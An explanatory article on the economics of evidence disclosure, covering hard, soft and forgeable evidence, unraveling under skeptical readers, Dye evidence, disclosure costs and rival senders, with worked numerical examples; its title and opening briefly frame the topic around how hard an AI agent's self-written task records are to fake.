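# Withheld and Forged Evidence: When Skeptical Readers Learn the Truth, and What Makes an AI Agent's Records Hard to Fake

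## What is the difference between hiding evidence and forging it?

Disclosure theory is the part of economics that studies how an interested party chooses which documents or test results to show someone who needs the information. A seller with an inspection report is in that position towards a buyer, and so is a manager towards investors. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave the field its present shape in 1981, when they worked out in separate papers what a sensible reader should make of evidence that the other side can withhold but cannot falsify. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are software that carries out a task over many steps and then often writes the report on how it went. A reader's conclusions should depend heavily on whether the party holding the evidence can only withhold true documents or can also produce false ones.

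A small example illustrates most of the argument. A project's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely. The sender knows the quality. The receiver sees only what the sender chooses to send, then estimates the quality. The sender wants the estimate to be as high as possible whatever the true quality is, while the receiver wants it to be accurate. In the notation that *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) uses for cases like this, the sender's payoff is the estimate, a, and the receiver's payoff is −(a − t)², where t is the true quality. The receiver therefore does best to estimate the average of the qualities it still thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one is. If it has learned nothing, its estimate is 3.

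Economists call the sender's private information its type. Here the type is the project's quality and, where it matters, which documents the sender holds. The message set M(t) contains every message that type t can send.

### What a piece of evidence proves

Ben-Porath and colleagues explain message sets with a piano example. A person either can play (type p) or cannot (type n), and may play a classical sonata (c) or bang at random (r). Someone who can play can do both, so M(p) = {c, r}, while someone who cannot play can only bang, so M(n) = {r}. Playing a sonata therefore proves that a person can play, but banging doesn't prove that they can't, since a pianist can also bang. Lipman (2023) gives a similar example with money in *Hotelling Lectures*. Someone with $20 can show $10 to prove they have at least that much, but can never prove that they don't have more in another pocket.

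In general, a message proves only that the sender is one of the types able to send it. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of someone who shows a deed to a house with her name on it, which proves only that she has owned a house or has obtained a forged document. Most readers ignore the second possibility without noticing. They are usually right to, but only because good forgeries of deeds are hard to get, and the deed is no better as proof than that assumption.

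In *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, Bull and Watson (2002) imagine a debtor and a creditor who disagree in court about whether the debtor has paid. If she has, she can produce a receipt and a cancelled cheque. The creditor can produce a bank notice of a bounced cheque only if the payment failed. Each side also has a friend or colleague who will testify in their favour whether or not the debtor paid. Bull and Watson call these testimonies "cheap documents" because they are available whatever happened, and they call everything else hard evidence. The distinction doesn't depend on stamps or signatures, so even a sworn statement is "cheap" if a liar could get one just as easily.

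So the thing to ask of any message is who could have sent it. Hard evidence is a message that only some types can send, so that showing it rules the others out. Soft information is a claim that every type could make. Forgeable evidence lies between them: it looks hard, but a type that it should exclude can produce it, always or with some probability. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, marks the two ends of the scale in one line. If M(t) contains only t, the sender has to tell the truth, and if M(t) contains every message, talk is cheap. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, fills in part of the middle, with certifiers whom the sender can stop from publishing, coarse grades, and thresholds that a sender can prove it has reached. For the 1-to-5 project the possibilities look like this:

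| Rule | What the sender of a 3 can send | Who can send a "4" |
|---|---|---|
| Forced disclosure | "3" | Only a 4 |
| A certificate the sender may withhold | "3" or silence | Only a 4 |
| A certificate for each threshold passed | "At least 1", "at least 2", "at least 3" | A 4 or a 5 (as "at least 4") |
| A certificate the sender may withhold or try to forge | "3" or silence and, with some probability, a passable "4" or "5" | A 4 always, a lower type with some probability |
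| Bare claims | Any number from 1 to 5 | Everyone |

The probability in the fourth row is the forgery rate, φ, which is the chance that a sender without the genuine evidence produces a copy that passes as genuine. The evidence is hard at φ = 0 and soft at φ = 1. In between, it is still informative. Suppose that everyone who holds the genuine certificate shows it and everyone else tries a copy. Seeing a certificate then multiplies the odds that the sender is genuine by 1/φ. Even odds become ten to one if the forgery rate is one in ten, but only two to one if it is one in two.

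### Passing for someone else

Hiding evidence means sending less of it than one could. A sender whose true type is 1 hides evidence by withholding the certificate, and a creditor does so by not mentioning a payment that arrived last week. Forging evidence means sending something that one's true type should not be able to send, as when a sender whose true type is 3 sends a "5".

A sender who hides evidence can only pass for someone who has less of it. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) uses Hart, Kremer and Perry's model of an "evidence game", in which each type of sender can either reveal itself or pass for any type below it. A lower type has less evidence, but isn't necessarily lower in quality. For example, a sender with a damning test result can pass for one who never ran the test, and will often look better for it. A sender who never ran the test would have to forge a good result to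 pass for one who has it.

When evidence can be hidden, it also matters who holds it. Bull and Watson call a cancelled cheque positive evidence of payment when the debtor shows it. Her failure to show it is negative evidence that she didn't pay, which is less reliable because a debtor who did pay can also withhold the cheque. In their simplest case, a document exists in one state of affairs and not in another, and one party holds it. A contract can pay that party for showing the document, but it can't make the party pay only in the state where the document exists, because the party would hide it to avoid paying.

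"Less than one could" assumes that there is a most complete thing to send. Usually there is, because the sender can hand over the whole file. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an exception, a pianist who plays both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece. Whichever piece she picks, she leaves her ability in the other style unproved, but it would be odd to accuse her of hiding it.

Forging is also puzzling, because if a non-owner can produce the deed, then the deed is in the non-owner's message set and sending it isn't impossible. By the general rule, the deed proves less than it seems to. The word "should" in the definition matters here. A document is supposed to show that its holder is one of certain types, and a forgery is a copy held by someone outside that group. A receiver who knows how common such copies are can allow for them, but one who takes the document at face value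 will estimate wrongly.

Many models assume that forgery is impossible. Bull and Watson explain in a footnote that this amounts to assuming that presenting an existing document costs nothing, while presenting one that does not exist has an infinite or at least prohibitive cost. On this view, how hard evidence is depends on how much it costs to forge. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) considers what happens when that cost is low. Each piece of evidence rules out one possibility, but the sender can also fabricate pieces for slightly more than the true ones cost, as might happen where checks are unreliable and lies are rarely discovered. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) covers the whole range with one number, k, which scales the cost of a lie. At k = 0 lying costs nothing, and as k grows without limit lying disappears.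 Kartik suggests several sources of these costs, including audits with penalties, the hours a manager spends "cooking the numbers", and a simple dislike of lying.

The effort needed to fake evidence can also change. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulates a labour market in which large language models make written job applications useless as a sign of ability. Employers hire workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. A job application was never hard evidence, since a weak candidate could write a good one with enough effort. Applications were informative because of the effort required, and language models remove most of it.

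### Why claims alone do not move the estimate

In an equilibrium, the sender and the receiver each do the best they can given what the other does. For any message that senders actually use, the receiver's estimate must also equal the true average quality of the projects whose senders use that message.

Without certificates, the sender of the 1-to-5 project can only make claims. If "it's a 5" led to an estimate of 4 and "it's a 2" led to an estimate of 2, every sender would say "it's a 5", because every sender prefers the higher estimate. But the average quality of all senders is 3, so an estimate of 4 would be wrong. All the messages in use must therefore lead to the same estimate, which is 3 because the estimates have to average 3.

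Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, make the same point with a job applicant called Sally. She wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. The firm wants her in it only if she is able. An able Sally says she is able, and so does the other one, so the firm ignores both. With even odds on her ability and the payoffs in their example, it gives her the easy job every time. The able Sally is the one who suffers, as she has a true and useful thing to say and no way to make it count. Give Sally a taste for the job that suits her and the problem vanishes: she says what she is, and the firm believes her. (Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts.)

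Soft claims can tell the receiver something even when the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth. Suppose senders with a 1 or a 5 say "extreme" and senders with a 2, 3 or 4 say "middling". Both groups average 3, so nobody gains by lying. The receiver learns which group the sender is in but can't use that information, because its estimate stays at 3 either way.

Claims can have more influence when the receiver has a richer choice than naming one number. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, describe a think tank that gets 2 if a lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and nothing if he passes neither. One of the reforms is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker wants to be at least three-quarters sure that a reform is good before he passes it. The think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also a third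 of the time when it is not. That leaves the lawmaker exactly three-quarters sure, and he follows the advice half the time. He always follows a recommendation of reform 1. Either recommendation is therefore worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to misreport and does better than the 0 it would get by saying nothing. Its advice changes what the lawmaker does even though, as with the project, all messages in use must be worth the same to the sender.

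Claims also regain some force when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the sender in this case in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that, under some further assumptions, talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences grow more alike. The 1-to-5 project shows why the ranges are coarse. Suppose the sender wants an estimate exactly one point above the truth, instead of as high as possible, and dislikes misses in either direction. It can then credibly say whether the project is a 1 or something better. "Something better" produces an estimate of 3.5, but a sender whose project is a 1 wants an estimate of 2, which is closer to 1 than to 3.5, so it tells the truth. No finer report would be credible, because if the receiver also believed "it's a 2", the sender with a 1 would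 say that instead. If the sender wants an estimate more than one and a quarter points above the truth, even the coarse message fails and the estimate is back at 3.

Hard evidence works without this overlap of interests. If a sender's project is a 5 and the sender shows a certificate that only a 5 can have, the receiver will estimate 5, however greedy it believes the sender to be. Once that sender has shown its certificate, the projects of the senders who stay silent average 2.5 instead of 3.

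## Why does a skeptical reader end up learning everything?

Once readers value silence at only 2.5, a sender with a 3 gains a reason to disclose. Each disclosure gives the next sender a reason to disclose, until only the worst sender is still silent, a process economists call unraveling.

Kip Viscusi published an early version of this result in 1978, in a note on markets with quality certificates. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published a paper on disclosure laws and takeover bids in 1980, and Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalized their result. Good sellers can be expected to find a way to stand out when many compete, but Grossman showed that the result also holds for a monopolist that sells to each customer only once, where one would expect a seller to mislead buyers most easily.

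For the 1-to-5 project, start with a receiver who reads nothing into silence and estimates 3 when it sees no certificate. Senders with a 4 or a 5 can do better than that, so they show their certificates. The receiver then has to lower its estimate for the silent ones, and the process repeats:

| Who is still silent | What silence is worth | Who does better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
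| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

These rounds don't have to be played out. A receiver who can follow the reasoning treats silence as a 1 from the start, and a sender who expects this discloses anything better than a 1.

The chain ends in the same place whatever the odds of each quality. Suppose that 96% of projects are 5s and that each lower quality makes up 1%. A reader at first values a silent project at 4.9, so the sender of a 5 gains only a tenth of a point by showing its certificate, but that is enough reason to show it. Once the 5s have disclosed, the silent projects average 2.5, so the 4s disclose too, followed by the 3s and the 2s. The reader ends up concluding that a silent project is a 1, even though 1s are very rare.

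### The proof, from the top down

Let the possible qualities be t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. A sender of any quality can either stay silent or show a certificate that proves that quality exactly. As before, the sender wants a high estimate and the receiver wants an accurate one.

In any equilibrium, the best type, tₙ, gets an estimate of at least tₙ, because it can always get tₙ by showing its certificate. No estimate can be higher than tₙ, so it gets exactly tₙ. The estimate that follows a message is the average of the types that send it, and an average can equal the highest value only if it includes no lower value. So no other type sends the best type's message.

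The next type down, tₙ₋₁, can therefore share its message only with lower types, so the receiver's estimate for it is at most tₙ₋₁. Its own certificate guarantees it at least tₙ₋₁, so the estimate is exactly tₙ₋₁, and by the same reasoning no lower type sends its message. The argument repeats down to t₁, so in every equilibrium the receiver's estimate equals the truth for every type. This is essentially the proof that Ben-Porath and colleagues give.

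Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion in one step by comparing averages. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. Because he can always show everything, he never has to accept an estimate lower than his data justify. The buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. In the project example, the five estimates must be at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and must average 3, so they must be exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

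Both proofs assume that the receiver responds sensibly to any certificate, even one it didn't expect. Milgrom points out that without this assumption there is another equilibrium, in which the buyer has decided to ignore the salesman and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Milgrom sets this equilibrium aside as unreasonable because a buyer looking at precise and relevant data has no good reason to ignore them.

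### Assuming the worst

The argument so far rules out every outcome except full disclosure. To show that full disclosure is an equilibrium, we must also specify what the receiver would believe after messages that nobody sends. Milgrom uses "extreme skepticism", which means the receiver assumes that any message comes from the worst type able to send it. With this skeptical belief, the receiver treats a silent sender as a 1, because a 1 can be silent, and a sender who says "at least 3" as a 3.

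The sender's best reply to such a receiver is to rule out every type below its own. It can't rule out its own type, and it gains nothing by ruling out higher ones. A sender with a 3 therefore proves that its project is at least a 3, and the receiver's skeptical estimate of 3 is correct.

Grossman explains this with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller, who knows how many, may say less than the whole truth but may not lie. If a box is labeled "at least six", a buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. The buyer can work this out without any experience of this seller or statistics about boxes.

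In equilibrium, the receiver also cannot respond to a message with a higher estimate than the worst type able to send it deserves. Otherwise, that type would send the message and be overrated, which the proof has shown to be impossible.

Presuming the worst of people is unfair in many settings, but here it doesn't hurt an honest sender, because anyone the receiver underrates can prove their project is better. A sender with a 4 who stays silent gets an estimate of 1, but it could have proved the 4 without giving anything up. Only a sender whose project is a 1 can't get a higher estimate.

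Low-quality senders lose the chance to hide among better ones. Without certificates, the receiver estimates every sender's quality at 3. With them, a sender of quality 1 loses two points and a sender of quality 2 loses one, while senders of quality 5 and 4 gain two and one. The average estimate is 3 either way, so a sender who doesn't yet know its quality has no reason to welcome certificates, and one who dislikes risk has a reason to oppose them. For example, if a sender's satisfaction is the square root of the estimate, it gets about 1.73 when everyone stays silent and about 1.68 on average when everyone discloses. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives an example of this kind, in which the sender would do best if the receiver learned nothing, yet full disclosure is the only equilibrium. Senders couldn't sustain an agreement to stay silent, because any sender who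 learned its quality was 5 would gain by disclosing it.

### What the argument needs

The receiver can learn everything even without exact certificates. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if and only if every type can prove that it belongs to some set of types in which it is the lowest. Threshold certificates meet this condition because a sender of type 3 can prove it is "at least 3", and the receiver's estimate then can't be below 3.

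A single pass mark doesn't let the reader learn everything. Suppose the only certificate available is "at least 4". The sender of a 5 can't prove more than the sender of a 4, so both show the certificate and the reader estimates each at 4.5. The other three senders stay silent, and the reader estimates each at 2. The reader learns nothing if certificates set only upper limits, such as "at most 3" or "at most 4". Even if these were impossible to fake, no sender would gain by showing one, so the estimate would stay at 3 for everybody.

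Grossman extends the argument to sellers who can't prove quality but can promise to pay if the product fails. Say a car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. A warranty that pays $6,000 on breakdown makes the car worth $10,000 either way, so the buyer no longer needs to know how likely a breakdown is. A cautious buyer values that protection at more than it costs a large seller to provide, so a full warranty is the best deal for the two of them together. A seller could prefer to offer less cover only if it left the buyer worse off, and a buyer who sees this won't buy. Incomplete cover therefore has the same effect as silence did with the apples. Grossman assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, which is doubtful for cars.

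Apart from the evidence itself, the argument rests on three assumptions about the people involved:

- **The receiver knows that the sender is informed.** Otherwise silence might come from a sender who has nothing to show. Milgrom concedes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- **Disclosure is free.** The 5s in the lopsided example above disclose at first for the sake of a tenth of a point, and even a small fee would be more than that.
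- **A better belief always brings a better response.** Each type has to gain something by separating itself from the types below.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives the first two as the standard conditions for full unraveling. But in the model of *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains an equilibrium even when disclosing is costly, as long as the cost never exceeds what the sender gains by avoiding the most pessimistic belief. Many ordinary decisions violate the third assumption.

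### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the receiver can only accept or reject the project. Accepting it is worth its quality minus 2.5 to the receiver, and rejecting it is worth nothing. The sender wants the project accepted whatever its quality. An employer deciding whether to hire an applicant at a fixed wage is in the receiver's position.

If the receiver is skeptical, senders with a 3, 4 or 5 prove it and the receiver accepts them, which is worth 0.9 to the receiver on average. But there is now another equilibrium, in which nobody shows anything and the receiver accepts everyone. Accepting is the right response to silence because the average project is a 3, which is above the bar. Accepting everyone is worth only 0.5 to the receiver on average, because that includes the 1s and 2s. The sender of a 5 could still prove its quality, and the receiver would think better of it, but it is accepted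 anyway, so it has no reason to start the chain of disclosures.

Permission to be vague sometimes lets the sender manage this even when the average is unfavorable. If the bar rises to 3.4, only a 4 or a 5 deserves acceptance, and the receiver would reject a project it knew nothing about. With threshold certificates, every sender with a 2 or better can show "at least 2" and no more. Those projects average 3.5, so the receiver accepts them, and it ends up accepting 80% of projects when 40% deserve it. This works because senders with a 1 can't produce the certificate. If senders could only show an exact certificate or stay silent, the 1s could join any group that stayed silent, and the receiver would accept only the 4s and 5s.

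Titova (2022), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, works through an example with a prosecutor and a judge. Defendants' guilt ranges from 0% to 100%, with every level equally likely, and the judge wants to convict those who are at least 70% guilty. She gains as much from a right conviction as she loses from a wrong one. The prosecutor knows each defendant's guilt level and always wants a conviction. In his best equilibrium, he proves that the defendant is at least 40% guilty whenever that is true, and says nothing more precise. Half of the defendants in that group are at least 70% guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She therefore convicts 60% of all defendants, although she knows that only 30% meet her standard. In the prosecutor's worst equilibrium, she convicts only the 30% she would convict if she knew every defendant's guilt level.

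The 60% figure comes from an earlier model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which the prosecutor designs an investigation in advance and commits to reporting whatever it finds. Titova shows that, with two actions and enough possible types, the sender can do equally well even if he cannot commit in advance, by choosing which true statement to make after learning the facts.

The 60% conviction rate depends on the condition about types. If defendants are simply guilty or innocent, the judge must convict all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent to reach that rate. But a prosecutor who had a message that got innocent defendants convicted would use it for all of them, and the judge would stop believing it. With finer grades of guilt, the message can cover the guilty and only the upper part of the innocent group, and the prosecutor cannot use it for the rest.

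Titova and Zhang (2025), in a later paper also called *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, extend the analysis to any finite number of actions. In every equilibrium, each type of sender gets at least what it could get by proving its type, and each action is the receiver's best choice given the mix of types that lead to it. Conversely, any plan that assigns one action to each type and meets both conditions is an equilibrium. In an example they discuss, quality is between 0 and 1, and the receiver picks a low, middle or high action, worth 0, 1 and 3 to the sender, according to whether expected quality is below a third, between a third and two-thirds, or above two-thirds. In the sender's best equilibrium, every quality above 0.44 gets the high action, and so does a thin band from about 0.17 to 0.23, which brings the group's average down to exactly two-thirds. A sender with quality 0.2 therefore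 does better than one with quality 0.3, who can't truthfully claim to belong to the group. The sender's average payoff is about 2.08, compared with 1.33 under full disclosure.

Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in all of these games, so the theory alone doesn't determine the outcome, which depends on how the receiver interprets silence or vagueness. Some interpretations are easier to defend than others. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* has an example in which skepticism looks contrived. A centrist incumbent knows whether the situation calls for a left-wing or a right-wing policy, and the two are equally likely. Voters get 1 from electing the challenger who fits the situation, 0 from electing the other challenger and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If he stays silent, they should keep him. Yet there is an equilibrium in which voters take silence as a sign that the situation calls for a left-wing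 policy and elect the left-wing challenger. The incumbent then loses whatever he does, so he may as well reveal everything. But he has the same reason to stay silent in both situations, so voters have no grounds for taking his silence as evidence that a left-wing policy is needed.

The paper's test is whether some group of types could announce a joint change of message that would benefit every member once the receiver understood who was in the group. The incumbent can make such an announcement, because in either situation he can say that he prefers to reveal nothing and ask voters to draw no conclusion. In the original 1-to-5 game, no group can, so full disclosure survives the test. A group that pooled would get an estimate equal to its own average, so its best member would do worse than by disclosing. Skepticism is therefore better justified when the receiver's response is finely graded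 than when it is a yes or a no.

### When proving one's type brings no gain

In the yes-or-no game, a good sender is indifferent about proving its quality. Other senders would be worse off, such as a buyer who proves to a monopolist that she values a product at $80 and then has to pay $80 for it. Ali and colleagues study senders like her, who never strictly gain from fully revealing their type. Their other cases are an insurance customer facing a single insurer and a politician with a veto who can reveal which policies she would accept.

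Vague evidence can be useful to such senders. Suppose the buyer's value is anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the product costs the seller nothing. If the seller learns nothing about the buyer's value, its best price is 0.5, and the buyer's average gain is 1/8. Now suppose the buyer can prove only which band her value falls in: the top half, the quarter below that, the eighth below that, and so on. The seller's best price for each band is the bottom of the band, so every buyer buys. The buyer's average gain rises to 1/6, and the seller's profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If a buyer sends an unexpected message, the skeptical seller assumes she has the highest value consistent with it, because buyers want their values to look low.

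Ali and colleagues prove that these bands are one possibility among very many. Under their conditions, any pair of average payoffs that an outsider could produce by designing the receiver's information can also arise, at least approximately, in an equilibrium where the sender only chooses which true evidence to show. Full disclosure is at one end of this range, which also includes complete secrecy. The result requires that senders don't gain from full revelation, that every message has a worst type that no other type able to send it would want to be mistaken for, and that the receiver's choices are robust to small changes in belief. It doesn't cover Grossman and Milgrom's sellers, because a good seller gains from proving its quality.

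### Rival senders

A second informed party with the opposite interest can recover much of the lost information. In the yes-or-no game with the bar at 2.5, silence followed by acceptance was an equilibrium. Suppose we add a rival who holds the same certificates and wants rejection. If the project is a 1 or a 2, the rival proves it, and otherwise the rival has no evidence that would help its case, so the receiver accepts exactly the projects it should.

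When the receiver hears from parties with conflicting interests, it doesn't even have to be skeptical. In the numerical estimate, suppose a naive receiver sticks to 3 unless somebody proves otherwise. If the truth is higher, the sender proves it, and if it is lower, the rival does. The receiver gets every case right without thinking about anyone's motives. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985) makes this point about receivers of limited sophistication.

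For a skeptical reader to learn everything, at least one sender must want the truth known, whatever it is. Milgrom and Roberts identified this condition, which Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize. The number of senders matters much less, since ten manufacturers whose products share a hazard may each prefer that buyers never hear of it. The senders must also have no practical way to misreport, as Vaccari (2023) notes.

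Rivals can also make up for weak evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a case based on 1995 work by Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi. Two lawyers both know how much damage lawyer 2's client did to lawyer 1's client. Lawyer 1 wants the judge to award a large sum, and lawyer 2 wants a small one. Lawyer 1 has no evidence. For each amount that is not the true one, lawyer 2 has a document proving that the damage was not that amount, but she may show only one document. If the damage is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, she can prove that it wasn't 5, or that it wasn't 4, and so on. The judge would learn very little from such a document on its own.

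Lawyer 1 speaks first and names an amount of damages. Lawyer 2 may then show one document, and she names an amount too. The judge accepts lawyer 1's figure unless lawyer 2 has disproved it, in which case he accepts lawyer 2's. Suppose lawyer 1 claims 5 when the truth is 3. Lawyer 2 proves that it wasn't 5 and says 1, and the judge awards 1. Had lawyer 1 said 3, lawyer 2 could not have disproved it, and the judge would have awarded 3. So lawyer 1 tells the truth. The judge doesn't need to know which lawyer wants what, or what range of damages is possible. If lawyer 1 did exaggerate, the judge would end up believing a false figure from lawyer 2, but the prospect of that keeps lawyer 1 honest. In equilibrium, the judge sees nothing that disproves lawyer 1's figure and is right to award it.

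## When can silence hide bad news even though nothing can be forged?

Unraveling happens only if the reader knows that a silent sender has a certificate. Often the reader doesn't know, because a seller who shows no inspection report may never have ordered an inspection.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the earnings. In one of the answers, now called Dye evidence, the sender holds a certificate with probability q, and otherwise holds nothing and can't prove that it holds nothing.

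Suppose that only half of the senders in the 1-to-5 game have a certificate. The half without one have projects that average 3. If the senders who could prove a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, they make up another fifth of all senders and average 1.5. The reader should therefore value silence at about 2.57. A sender who can prove a 2 is then better off saying nothing, while anyone who can prove a 3 still does so, so the chain of disclosures stops at 3.

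### Where the chain stops

Let v* be the reader's estimate when it sees nothing. A sender with a certificate shows it if the value is above v* and hides it if the value is below. So v* has to be the average over two groups, the senders with nothing to show and the senders hiding values below v*. This definition is circular, because v* determines who hides and the hiders help determine v*. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, corrected Dye's analysis, and their condition for the cutoff amounts to a balance:

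(1 − q) × (m − v*) = q × (average shortfall below v*)

Here m is the average of all values, and a value above v* counts as a shortfall of zero. The left side is the loss to senders with nothing to show, because the reader suspects them. The right side is the gain to hiders from being grouped with them. The two must be equal because the reader is right on average about the silent senders. As v* rises from the lowest possible value to m, the left side falls to zero and the right side rises from zero, so exactly one v* makes them equal.

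For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, m is one half. A value falls below v* with probability v*, and then by v*/2 on average, so the average shortfall is v*²/2. Solving the equation gives

v* = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Chance that the sender has evidence (q) | What silence is worth (v*) | Share of all senders who are silent | Share of silent senders who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
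| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

In the third row, one sender in a hundred has nothing to show, and that lets nine others hide what they have. Full unraveling requires the reader to be almost certain that the sender has evidence. When q is near 1, v* is roughly the square root of 1 − q, so making the chance that the sender has nothing a hundred times smaller makes v* only ten times smaller. To bring the cutoff down to 0.01, that chance must be about one in 9,800. A log showing that a test took place could therefore help the reader a lot even if it left out the result.

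Skepticism also starts to harm honest senders. Senders with no evidence to show have projects worth 0.5 on average, but at q = 0.99 the reader values those projects at 0.09.

The cutoff v* also gives silence its lowest possible value. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) separates two effects of a higher cutoff. More of the silent senders are hiding something, which lowers the reader's estimate, but the values they hide are better, which raises it. The first effect is stronger up to v*, and the second is stronger beyond it. With q = 0.5, silence is worth 0.433 if the reader thinks that senders hide only values below 0.2, 0.414 if the reader thinks the cutoff is v*, and 0.425 if the reader thinks it is 0.6.

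Bad news from another source can lead a company to disclose evidence it had hidden. Suppose a company can prove a value of 0.3, and q is 0.5. It stays silent because investors value a silent company at 0.41. Then investors learn from elsewhere that the value is below 0.5. They now value a silent company at only about 0.21, so the company shows its 0.3. Jung and Kwon point out that managers who respond to bad news with proof that things aren't as bad as feared probably had the proof all along.

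Silence also becomes a stronger sign of failure the longer it lasts. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Hyun Song Shin in which a manager may receive proof of a project's outcome at any of several dates, and discloses successes at once but never failures. Suppose success and failure are equally likely and proof arrives with probability one half at each date. The market puts the chance of success at a third after one silent date, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. A success proved late therefore raises the share price more than one proved early. If managers had to disclose whatever they received, silence wouldn't change the market's estimate, and a success would raise the price by the same amount at any date.

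### When showing evidence costs something

A sender who certainly has evidence may still withhold it because disclosing it is expensive. An audit costs money, and good sales figures may attract a competitor. Robert Verrecchia modeled this in 1983 with a fixed cost, c, that the sender pays for each disclosure.

Suppose again that values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that everyone below some cutoff stays silent. The reader then values silent senders at half the cutoff. A sender exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by disclosing or by staying silent, so the cutoff minus c equals half the cutoff, and the cutoff is 2c. At c = 0.1, senders below 0.2 stay silent and the reader values them at 0.1. If c is one half or more, nobody discloses.

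This reader knows that every silent sender is holding something back, but it can't assume the worst, because a sender with 0.15 won't pay 0.1 to raise the estimate by 0.05. Disclosure also leaves senders poorer on average when they have to pay for it, because the average estimate is 0.5 whatever they do, and at c = 0.1 four-fifths of them buy certificates.

*Random Disclosure Costs* covers both explanations of silence with one model, in which the sender has a disclosure cost that the reader can't see. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye evidence, and if it is the same for everyone, the result is Verrecchia's model. When the two are combined, with q = 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 for senders who have evidence, the disclosure cutoff is 0.52, compared with 0.41 for doubt about whether the sender has evidence alone and 0.2 for the cost alone.

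If costs vary more widely, there is no single cutoff. A company with disappointing results may publish them because doing so costs it little, while a company with better results may stay silent because it has more to fear from competitors. *Random Disclosure Costs* fits this version of the model to a sample of managers' earnings forecasts, which include many negative surprises, and estimates that costs are high on average and differ a lot between companies. If the cost were fixed, companies would disclose some mildly bad news, but nothing below the cutoff.

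Full disclosure can survive even a fixed cost of disclosing if very large losses are common enough. Suppose that losses worse than any given level average twice that level. If a company that lost 100 stayed silent along with every company that lost more, it would be valued as if it had lost 200, so it would pay up to 100 to disclose. A company that lost 1,000 would pay up to 1,000, so silence does not become attractive as losses grow.

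A fixed cost of disclosure can also leave more than one equilibrium. In the earlier example where 96% of projects are 5s, silence is worth 4.9 if nobody discloses. With a fee of 0.2, the sender of a 5 won't pay to gain 0.1, so everyone can stay silent. But if the reader expects the 5s to disclose, silence is worth at most 2.5, and everyone except the 1s pays the fee. *Random Disclosure Costs* favors the equilibrium in which silence is worth most, here the one with no disclosure, on the grounds that silent senders could explain themselves and be believed.

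Doubt about whether the sender has evidence can remove this ambiguity. In a numerical case in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), only one equilibrium remains once the chance that the sender has no evidence exceeds about 0.4%. But in the example with the 5s, the ambiguity remains even if a tenth of senders have no certificate. In one equilibrium the 5s who can disclose do so, and in another nobody discloses.

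### Taking risks to have something to show

So far the sender has only chosen what to show. In *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014; final version 2018), the sender is a manager who also secretly picks one of two projects. The first makes the firm worth 4 for certain. The second makes it worth 6 or 0 with equal odds, which averages 3. She later gets proof of the outcome with probability q, and she wants the market's estimate of the firm's value to be high.

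If the market expects her to play safe, it values silence at 4. She can then secretly take the gamble, show a 6 if she has one and otherwise say nothing. She would average 4 + q, more than the 4 she would get by playing safe, so the market can't reasonably expect the safe choice. When q is one half or less, she gambles in the only equilibrium. At q = 0.5 the market values silence at 2, and she averages 3. Switching to the safe project wouldn't help, because she would get 4 when she could prove it and 2 when she couldn't, which also averages 3.

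The market isn't fooled here, and the manager herself is worse off for being able to hide things. If she had no control over what the market saw, she would choose the safe project and get 4. For q above one half, she gambles with probability 2(1 − q). At q = 0.9 she gambles one time in five, and the firm is worth 3.8 on average. At q = 1, unraveling leaves her no reason to gamble.

A manager who can hide failures receives the true outcome or the value of silence, whichever is higher. Bad outcomes therefore hurt her less than they should, but she still gets full credit for good ones. This can make her prefer a worse project, though only one that is worse by a limited amount.

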